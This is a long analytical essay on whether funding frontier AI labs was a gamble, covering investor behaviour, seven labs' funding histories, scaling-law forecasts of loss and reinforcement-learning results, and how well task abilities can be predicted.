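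They probably do, but investors' enthusiasm for founders can be misplaced. Diag Davenport, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Chicago, studied 16,054 young companies that had attended startup training programmes, Institutional Investor reported. He trained an algorithm on information available early in each company's life and found that about half of the investments were predictably bad, meaning that investors could have expected better returns from other deals available at the time. Only 5% of the companies the algorithm rated poorly were later sold, went public or raised a late funding round.

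The investors seemed to pay more attention to the founders in the bad investments and more to the product in the good ones. These were mostly tiny companies, and the pattern doesn't prove that attention to founders caused the mistakes. But if it holds for AI labs, famous researchers can count on being funded partly because investors overestimate how much they can learn from a founder's reputation. Their funding would then be predictable, but it would be little help in predicting their results.

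### What happened to seven labs

The table compares seven labs by what they raised early on, what investors had to go on, and what came of it.

| Lab and year founded | Early money | What investors had to go on | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious, 2010 | More than $100 million without a frontier model | A theory based on the brain, a CAPTCHA reader and other small milestones | A move into robotics, then a sale to Alphabet's Intrinsic in 2022 |
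| DeepMind, 2010 | Roughly $50 million before its sale | The founders, and later a program that learned to play Atari games | Google bought it in 2014 and paid for years of losses. It now builds Google's Gemini models |
| Anthropic, 2021 | About $700 million in two rounds before it released Claude in 2023 | Founders who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3, and their new research | Much larger rounds, frontier models and a stock-market listing in late 2026 |
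| Inflection, 2022 | $225 million before its first chatbot, then $1.3 billion | A co-founder of DeepMind, and later the chatbot | Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff in 2024 |
| Adept, 2022 | $415 million | Two inventors of the Transformer, and a demonstration of software that could use websites | Amazon hired the leaders and much of the staff in 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | About $8 billion in reported rounds | Sutskever's record, and for Nvidia a look at secret research | No reported product by early November 2026 |
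| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | $2 billion before its first product | The reputations of Murati and her team | A service for adapting models, an open model, and a $5 billion round still unfinished in early November 2026 |

All seven raised tens of millions of dollars or more before they had a product, so strong founders did not need a frontier model to get started. The total for Safe Superintelligence is somewhat uncertain. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at $7 billion.

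Inflection and Adept both had strong founders and plenty of money, and both stopped being independent frontier labs within about two years. In March 2024 Inflection announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders and most of its employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection had produced a respectable model roughly as planned but had no obvious way to pay for the bigger ones it would need to keep up.

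Adept was more open about the money. When its leaders left for Amazon in June 2024, the company said that continuing with its original plan would have required devoting a lot of attention to fundraising for its models. Investors in both companies reportedly got back about what they had invested, or more. The deals ended the original plans, but the researchers kept working on AI at companies that had far more to spend.

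Large buyers make labs easier to fund from the start. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors are more willing to fund an early experiment if they know an established company may buy the startup if it later runs short of money. Biotech companies have long benefited from this, since they can sell a promising drug to a pharmaceutical company after the first tests. Of the seven labs, two became part of Google or Alphabet, and most of the people at two others went to Microsoft or Amazon. An AI lab that runs short of money therefore has a better alternative to closing than most startups do, as long as its researchers are still in demand.

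DeepMind's history after 2014 is weaker evidence about startup funding because Google covered its losses, which were around £470 million in both 2018 and 2019, so DeepMind did not have to find new investors. Kerr and colleagues note that large companies often find it hard to end projects that are going badly, because they can keep paying and the managers responsible have careers to protect. DeepMind also gave Google little reason to consider stopping, since its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

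An AI lab's funding can depend heavily on when it raises money. In April 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and people connected with it. FTX went bankrupt that November. If Anthropic had planned the round for the winter, it would have had to find most of the money elsewhere, however well its research was going. Investors call this financing risk, the danger that a healthy company needs its next round when money is scarce.

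A lab can protect itself by raising more money at once. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain that this makes it harder for investors to stop funding the lab if early results are poor, and losing that option can be enough to deter them from backing very experimental companies. Anthropic found other backers in 2023, and Zvi, in the weekly newsletter *AI #195*, noted its stock-market listing in late 2026.

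### Labs that could not raise money

The seven labs are a biased sample, because hardly anyone hears of a lab that never got funded. Suppose 1,000 labs each have a 50% chance of raising each round. After three rounds, about 125 would have succeeded every time, and their directors could all honestly report that raising money was straightforward. Moskovitz saw Vicarious from a similar position, although he also knew many other technology companies.

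A few failures were too large to miss. Argo AI, which developed self-driving cars with money from Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 after failing to attract new investors. Element AI, a Canadian company with its own research lab, had raised about $257 million before the software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 for a reported $230 million. Stability AI, known for its image generator, came closer to what Moskovitz had in mind. It ran short of cash in 2024, its chief executive left, and new investors kept it going with much less money than its earlier ambitions required.

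None of the three companies was a frontier lab that investors abandoned purely because its experiments had failed. Argo and Element AI were trying to sell products, and Stability's image generator was popular but did not bring in enough money. Small research labs that investors turn down usually disappear without an announcement, so nobody knows how many there have been.

Most of the large rounds in the table took place during the AI boom of the 2020s, so they are weak evidence of how investors would have treated a disappointing lab in 2018. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe their earlier study of startups that first received venture capital between 1984 and 2004, in which the same investors took bigger risks in good times than in bad ones. Startups funded when money was plentiful failed more often, but those that went public were worth more and had more patents.

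Vicarious and DeepMind are more relevant to that question, and they support Moskovitz's view. Each raised tens of millions of dollars, about the size of the 2017 grant, when AI was much less fashionable, based on its founders and some modest demonstrations.

### Whether a run of failures would have ended the funding

One commenter was talking mainly about research results, and Moskovitz mainly about funding. At these labs, good results and steady funding did not always go together. Vicarious raised money for years without a breakthrough, while Inflection built a good model and still gave up its independence.

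Moskovitz and the commenter mainly disagree about what happens to a lab after several expensive failures in a row. Moskovitz expected the lab to raise a smaller round, while the commenter thought it might not be able to raise enough to reach the next impressive model. How much this disagreement matters depends on how likely the lab is to raise each round.

Suppose a lab has to raise money three times before it has a model that attracts very large sums. If it has an 80% chance each time, its chance of getting through all three rounds is 0.8³, or about 51%. A grant that makes one of those rounds unnecessary raises this to 64%. If the chance is 98% each time, the same grant raises it only from about 94% to 96%. Moskovitz's doubts about the effect of the grant make sense if OpenAI's chances in each round were near 98%, but they are much harder to defend if one or two poor years would have brought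 those chances down to 80%.

We can't work out OpenAI's figure from other labs' records, but those records suggest what it would have depended on. Investors stayed with Vicarious while it kept producing small, presentable results, even though the large result never came. A lab whose biggest experiment fails can also show investors small results if its smaller projects are going well. If everything it tries for two years fails, it has only its founders' reputations left to offer. Investors who finance companies in stages should then stop at some point, because they pay for tests to act on the results.

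Moskovitz was probably right that a strong team could have raised another $30 million after one disappointing year, even in 2018. His case is much weaker for a lab with a long run of failures, and weaker still if its next convincing experiment costs several times as much as the last. Such a lab's best remaining offer might have come from a large technology company that wanted its researchers. They would then have continued their work, possibly with more money, but the lab would no longer have decided what they worked on.

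## The view that scaling laws made training a forecastable investment

A lab that only wants a larger version of a model it already knows how to build may not need much luck, because it can fit a scaling law to cheap small models and use it to forecast the loss of one that costs thousands of times as much. People who hold this view can accept that searching for new methods is a gamble, as long as labs spend much of their money on known ones.

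The view gained support from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys such results, gives their formula for compute as L = (K/C)⁰·⁰⁵, where L is the loss, C is the compute and K is a fitted constant. Under this formula, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. That improvement is expensive, but a lab could estimate it before paying for the compute.

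The formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss close to zero, and nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty. Later versions therefore include a minimum loss.

### The formula and a worked example

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

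L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a word or a piece of one.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable.
- A and a describe how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows.
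- B and b do the same for the limited amount of data.

The printed constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. N⁰·³⁴ is then about 4,870 and D⁰·²⁸ about 2,520, so

L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. If a lab has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly, it multiplies both N and D by the square root of ten, which gives 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The part of the loss due to model size falls to 0.056 and the part due to data to 0.118, so L ≈ 1.86.

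The geometric average of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%. A planner can calculate this before buying any chips, but the calculation doesn't show what the improvement is worth to a customer.

### Checking the constants

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got different numbers. Part of the error came from rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the part of the loss due to data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped too early because DeepMind's researchers averaged the errors instead of adding them, which the researchers confirmed. Stopping early also explained their implausibly small margins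 of error, which would have required some 600,000 training runs.

| Constants | E | A | a | B | b | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| The same before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

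All three sets of constants predict losses for the 70-billion-parameter model that are within 0.05 of one another, but they differ proportionally more on the improvement from the next run. Ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss by about 0.07 with the printed constants but only by about 0.05 with the refit, roughly a quarter less. That difference matters more than the level of the loss to someone deciding whether to pay for the larger run.

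The constants also depend on the training text, so a lab with its own data has to fit the formula itself. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted it to results on C4, another large collection of web pages, and got a floor of about 1.87 and an exponent of 0.353 for both model size and data.

Splitting extra compute evenly between parameters and tokens is fairly safe under any of these constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the formula that the best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to compute raised to the power (a − b)/(a + b), which is close to zero when the exponents a and b are similar. For every tenfold increase in compute, the best ratio rises by about 25% with the printed constants and falls by about 6% with the refit.

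Kaplan's team had instead recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference partly to the earlier experiments, which used the same number of tokens and the same training schedule for every model, and mostly tested very small models. By then, several labs had trained huge models on only about 300 billion tokens, including DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. To test their advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model of the worked example, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried.

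A well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's calculated loss of 1.99 with about a quarter of the compute according to the printed constants, or a little over two-fifths according to the refit. The loss curve is smooth even for a poorly balanced series of models, so a lab in 2021 could have forecast its loss accurately and still paid more than twice what it needed to.

### Forecasts of actual runs

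The most famous such forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. They fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve included a floor below which the loss would not fall. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate. OpenAI had built its training system to behave the same way at every size because tuning the full-sized model by trial and error was impractical.

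OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the run started, so it can't have been the reason for starting. But it used no partial results from the run, so OpenAI could have made it earlier. A bigger problem is that the evidence comes from OpenAI itself and concerns private code, and a company whose forecast had failed would have had little reason to publish it.

Bowman (2023) wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that the small models needed about 0.1% of the resources that GPT-4 did. At that ratio, the small models for a $100 million run would cost $100,000. Investors who fund research in stages usually have to spend much more than this before they learn anything about the next stage.

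Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues released the experiments behind *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), so outsiders can check their work more easily. They trained 104 models and fitted a formula to a handful of the small ones, which took about 100 hours to train on one A100, a common training chip. The formula closely predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which took more than 300 times as much compute. This was a useful test because companies often train a small model on far more text than Hoffmann's formula recommends, accepting less efficient training to get a model that is cheaper to run.

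Those 100 hours don't include the time Gadre's team first spent training 435 models to find good settings. A later study suggests that this step decides whether the method works at all. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable curve. With 64, they could see a curve but it predicted poorly, and they needed 256 for an accurate forecast. Small models are very sensitive to their settings, so results from untuned ones are weak evidence about the method.

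Even careful forecasts get less accurate the further they extend beyond the data. When Lourie's team repeated the fit on separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor. No one can tell where a curve will level off until it starts to flatten. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar problem in DeepMind's own data. Hoffmann's formula described the full set of runs well, but when the researchers fitted it without the larger runs, its predictions for those runs got worse as the gap in compute grew.

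Under these conditions, a lab could still repeat OpenAI's success at 10,000 times the compute, but it shouldn't count on doing so without OpenAI's engineers and test runs.

### The case for calling it an investment

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) wrote that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. They thought development was moving from "artisanal trial-and-error to more of a predictable engineering process", in which a lab could calculate the resources it needed for a result and compare their cost with the result's value. They likened model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The loss keeps improving if a lab increases all of them together, but a shortage of one limits the benefit of adding more of the others.

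Bowman similarly argued that scaling laws let research teams propose projects costing many millions of dollars with "reasonable confidence" that they will produce economically valuable systems. He pointed to OpenAI's first three GPT models. The original could label text but rarely write coherently, while GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks. Their designs hardly differed, but GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much compute to train, which suggests that OpenAI improved the model mostly by spending more on training.

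Bowman worked at Anthropic as well as New York University, and several of Ganguli's co-authors had founded the company, so they were describing the argument their employer used to raise money. They also acknowledged limits to that argument. Bowman wrote that a lab investing in a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting valuable abilities without knowing which ones.

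The main risk the formula removes is that a known method will stop working when a lab makes the model bigger. That is a large part of the danger for a lab whose next run will take half its money. A venture capitalist would still want to know whether customers will pay and whether a rival is about to train something better.

### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, labs now use a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers usually measure progress by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Because it can't exceed 100%, they often fit an S-shaped curve to it.

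The largest published study of such curves comes from a team mostly at Meta. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of time on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Their formula is

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)ˢ).

C is the compute used so far, M is the amount of compute at which half of the total improvement has occurred, and s sets how steep the curve is.

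The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted a curve to its pass rate over the first 50,000. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast the run up to 45,000. Both forecasts closely matched the pass rate on problems held out of training. Three separate runs of their recipe, ScaleRL, gave ceilings on the pass rate within about 0.02 of each other.

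These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate only a short way. Khatri's team made them after using between a third and a half of the run's compute, by fitting the larger model's curve to that model's early results. By contrast, a lab that forecasts loss from tiny models can cancel the large run before paying for it.

Even a crude forecast is also likely to be close once an S-shaped curve flattens. Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 0.21, its ceiling is 0.61, M is 10,000 hours and s is 1. The ceiling is the one Khatri's team estimated for ScaleRL, and the other numbers are invented. The pass rate would be 0.54 after 50,000 hours and 0.57 after 100,000. A forecast of no improvement over the second 50,000 hours would be off by only three percentage points.

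Even a short forecast can easily go wrong. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) followed two training runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code, to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. A straight line against the logarithm of compute and an S-shaped curve both fitted the early results, so those results did not show which shape each run would follow. The mathematics run stayed close to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off.

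| Forecast | What the researchers predicted | Distance in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Loss on OpenAI's private code | About 10,000 times | Highly accurate, by OpenAI's account |
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss on web text | About 300 times | Close |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Pass rate on similar mathematics problems | 2 times | Close |
| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | Pass rate on similar mathematics problems | 2.8 times | Close |
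| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | Scores on tests from several fields | Nearly 2 times | One run kept rising and the other levelled off |

Reinforcement learning is hard to predict partly because a model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves, whereas the text used in pre-training does not depend on what the model has learned. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted larger runs from small ones, so the short distances in the table may not be a permanent limit. But in the game Craftax, the best results for each amount of compute did not follow one straight line on logarithmic axes throughout training.

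A lab planning a new model from scratch would like to forecast the results of both pre-training and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tried this. The loss after pre-training largely determined the score at a reference point in reinforcement learning, but the rate of improvement from there was much noisier. Any error in forecasting the loss also adds to the error in forecasting the score.

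This matters more as the second stage, reinforcement learning, grows. Khatri's team noted that this stage took less than 4% as much compute as pre-training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but that OpenAI had increased the compute it used for this stage more than tenfold between two generations of its reasoning models. The share of a lab's budget whose results it can forecast from cheap runs may therefore be shrinking, even though the forecasts have improved.

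### What has to stay the same

A lab can trust a fitted curve only while the conditions behind it hold, and one of those conditions is a sufficient supply of text. Hoffmann's team trained every model on less than one full pass through their data, so D in the formula stands for tokens the model has not seen before. If a lab had ten times Chinchilla's compute but only the same 1.4 trillion tokens, it could put all the extra compute into a larger model. The published constants then give a loss of 1.89, compared with 1.86 if model size and data had grown equally. However large the model, the loss would stay above about 1.85. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens to keep size and data in balance, far more than anyone was using.

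The run also has to remain stable. Some of the reinforcement-learning methods Khatri's team tried broke down after about 4,000 hours. A curve fitted to the data from before the breakdown doesn't predict it, and a lab with money for only one large run can't average over several.

The method also has to stay the same, which is the most awkward condition for a frontier lab. Khatri's team found that, for one recipe, computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Nobody could have predicted this from the old curve, however well it fitted. If a rival finds such an improvement, even an accurate forecast can become commercially worthless.

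### Sutskever's argument, and what can be said against it

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*) that companies had loved pre-training because it gave them "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". They could add compute and data and know they would get something. He said that putting money into research is much harder, where a company can only tell its researchers to go and come up with something.

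He dated the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025 and thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. His main reason was that pre-training will run out of data. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. By the printed constants, such an increase would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.81, but that doesn't settle his doubt, which was about abilities. He thought the deeper problem was that models generalise much worse than people do, and he did not expect more of the same training to fix it.

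If Sutskever is right, training was a forecastable investment for about five years, and labs again depend on research whose results they can't predict. He thought this research could be done with little compute. The experiments behind the Transformer used no more than 64 graphics processors each, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, used two. Patel objected that people adopted the Transformer only after it had kept working at larger and larger scales, and asked how a lab with fifty ideas could identify the next Transformer without as much compute as its rivals. Sutskever agreed about the history but said his company had enough compute to convince itself and others that an idea worked.

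The argument suits him, since his company was competing with labs that had far more money, but that doesn't make it wrong. He also conceded that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training for its Gemini models, although he was relying on Twitter posts.

The reinforcement-learning results also give some support to the view that scaling still suffices. Khatri's larger model beat the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so a bigger pre-trained model was still worth having. Bowman had argued in 2023 that researchers might plausibly overcome many limits of language models within the same technical approach, though he acknowledged that many experts disagreed. In a 2022 survey, 51% of language-technology researchers thought that some important problems would require structure designed by experts. All this is a good reason to expect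 further returns from known methods, but weaker evidence that a lab could stop looking for new ones, because Khatri's team got its smooth curve only after comparing many variations of the method.

Scaling laws do make that search cheaper. Lourie and colleagues tested this on an old dispute about where to put the Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a moderate range. Researchers had needed nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to settle it. Lourie's team reached the same answer with small models, for about the cost of a handful of runs with a billion parameters. But when they extended the curve for each design separately, the worse design appeared to be better at sizes they hadn't tested, so they also had to consider how hard each design was to tune. Khatri's team likewise found that some methods look better with little compute and fall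 behind with more. Both studies compared methods that people had already thought of.

The search also takes much of the money. According to Lourie's team, experiments now cost more than the final training run in developing a model. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on them. Some of these experiments are the small runs a lab uses to make its forecasts, and many others test modest improvements that are fairly likely to work. But a lab that can predict the loss of its final run to two decimal places may have forecast the results of less than half of its development spending.

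## Whether a forecast of loss is a forecast of what a model can do

A lab that has forecast a model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do, since that is what customers pay for. Often the loss and the score on a task improve together. But the loss can also fall smoothly as models get larger while a task score stays near zero for several sizes and then rises sharply.

Ganguli and colleagues collected well-known examples of scores rising sharply with model size. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Scores for DeepMind's Gopher models rose similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing earns 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, but the full model, with 280 billion,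 scored 60%.

Ganguli's team compared predicting a model's loss and its specific abilities to predicting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. The loss averages over so much text that a model can become much better at adding three-digit numbers without visibly changing the loss.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. A model that is right 90% of the time at each step completes about 12% of such tasks, and one that is right 99% of the time completes about 82%.

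The table follows a series of models in which each makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

| Mistakes per step | 20-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.004% | Almost none |
| 20% | 1.2% | Almost none |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% |

The models improve at a constant rate, but someone who looks only at completed 20-step tasks sees almost no successes from the first two models and then rapid progress. A small test makes the early progress even harder to detect. The second model completes 1.2% of tasks, so on a test of 100 tasks it has a 31% chance of completing none, and its researchers might conclude that it lacks the ability.

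Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, has the same effect on sums with several digits. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 argument by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues that abilities may only seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. Accuracy and exact match can jump while the probability the same models assign to each correct token rises smoothly.

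This argument is more useful to a forecaster than to a customer. A lab can forecast the accuracy of each step and calculate how often the model will complete the task. But a customer who needs a correct set of accounts gets little from one with a mistake in it, so for that customer the jump is real. The lab's calculation also magnifies small errors in the forecast. A forecast of 95% accuracy per step implies that the model will complete 36% of 20-step tasks, while 96% implies 44%. And if a model can notice and correct its own mistakes, the steps aren't independent and the calculation is only a rough guide.

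What a model can do also depends on how people use it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A forecast based on earlier prompts would have missed this improvement, even if it predicted the loss accurately.

### Why wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice scores are often no easier to forecast than other test scores, even though the model only has to pick an option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct text, but the test score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

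For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options, so it picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 6% and the wrong one 7%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at about 2.8 compared with 3.9, but it gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer's team tested five families of models on twelve standard sets of multiple-choice questions and measured how closely the score on each question followed the compute used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, which is the loss with its sign reversed. That share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer only with the other options, and it fell further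 when they marked each answer right or wrong.

They also tried the Brier score, which uses the probability the model gave each option, but this did not restore the lost correlation. So a scoring rule that gives partial credit is not always enough to make a task predictable. They suggested that forecasters might have to model the wrong answers as well.

These correlations are for single questions, and a score over thousands of questions averages out some of the noise. Gadre's team, whose loss forecasts held up well over a 300-fold increase in compute, likewise found the average over many tasks easier to predict than individual ones. This is some reassurance for a lab that wants a generally better model, but not for one that has promised a hospital a particular skill.

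### Luck within a training run

Some abilities appear suddenly even on a smooth measure. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a set of small public language models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten models of each size, each starting from different random numbers.

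In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, but at different points in training. In the plotted training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next, which exact-match scoring can't explain.

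The researchers traced the jumps to the network's attention patterns, which control what earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When they copied the patterns from later in training into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that chance had a similar effect on models trained to add numbers and tested on longer sums. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, depending on the random numbers used at the start of training. If researchers train only one model of each size, the curve of performance against size may look smooth or sudden depending on which group each model falls into.

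This gives the lottery view some support even within the training run, where scaling laws seemed to have removed most of the luck. A lab that can afford only one large run might miss an ability that the model would have gained with different random starting values. But the largest of these Pythia models is more than 400 times smaller than GPT-3, and the larger Pythia models learned the tasks earlier and more reliably. Luck may still matter for abilities that are only just within a frontier model's reach, but testing this would require training the same frontier model many times, which no lab is likely to do.

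### How well forecasts of task scores have done

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre's team had used. Scores improved smoothly as the loss fell, following a simple formula, on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores showed no trend, were very noisy, jumped, rose and then fell, or fell as models improved.

The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On a language test called HellaSwag, two collections of training text looked equally good when the researchers measured the loss on ordinary web pages, but one looked much better when they measured it on computer code. Results on another test, CommonsenseQA, followed a clean trend in one study but not in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

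The 39% probably underestimates how much can be forecast, because it counts only tasks that follow one kind of formula. Some of the irregularity also came from the experiments. A test called BoolQ showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend appeared in a study with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues thought better techniques might overcome these problems. Still, a lab can't assume that performance on a task will follow a model's loss without checking.

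Even a perfect forecast of the loss may not help much in predicting what a model can do. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a standard formula to predict scores on 66 tasks from the actual loss. The predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average. But most of the models were small and their scores on some tests hardly changed, so the low average error is weak evidence that the formula predicts well. On MMLU, the formula was off by about 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for guessing the average score of earlier models.

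Their own method, a small neural network, missed by 1.99 points on average. It used the probabilities of individual tokens, which the average loss doesn't show, along with the scores from the first 20% of the training run. It also picked the better of two competing models about 77% of the time, compared with about 64% for the formula. This would help an investor who pays in stages, because the lab could stop a bad run early, though only after paying for a fifth of it.

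The loss is more dependable for comparing designs. In their later work on small models, Lourie and colleagues relied on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. A lab can therefore use the loss to choose between two network designs even if it can't predict what either model will be able to do. If it also changes the training data, the comparison may no longer hold.

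### Forecasts that worked

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) got much more encouraging results by using test scores instead of loss. It collected the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks. Among 77 of them, three measures made by combining these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

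They then used weaker models' results to predict how strong models would do on harder tasks. These tasks tested several abilities that other researchers had said appear suddenly, and included agent tasks, in which a model takes actions over many rounds. Their formula accurately predicted GPT-4's agent scores from those of clearly weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The predictions held up, including for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This makes it much less likely that they had only fitted a curve to results they already knew.

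To predict GPT-4's agent scores, Ruan and colleagues needed its scores on easier tests, which nobody can have until the model exists. A lab that wants a forecast before training must first predict those easier scores from compute. Within each family of models, they found that general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. But the families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, and forecasts across families based on compute alone were much worse. The method is therefore better suited to a lab that is scaling up an old training recipe than to one that has just changed its recipe and may have to measure again how ability rises with compute.

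*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent attempt to forecast a model's score on a task before training it. Small models score close to zero on the tests it covers, which leaves nothing to extrapolate, so the team gave the models hints, such as part of a worked solution, and varied the amount of help.

The researchers tested Delphi, a series of models trained with increasing amounts of compute, on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Without hints, the models scored close to zero until training used 10²² arithmetic operations. When the researchers showed them half the words of a worked solution, even models trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. More help raised the score in much the same way as more compute, so the researchers could fit one S-shaped formula to both, then set the amount of help to zero to estimate scores without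 hints.

One forecast used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, with predictions mixed in from a stronger model that could see the solutions. It came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% scored by a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. The usual method missed by 13 points. Across the families of models and tests studied, mixing in these predictions reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

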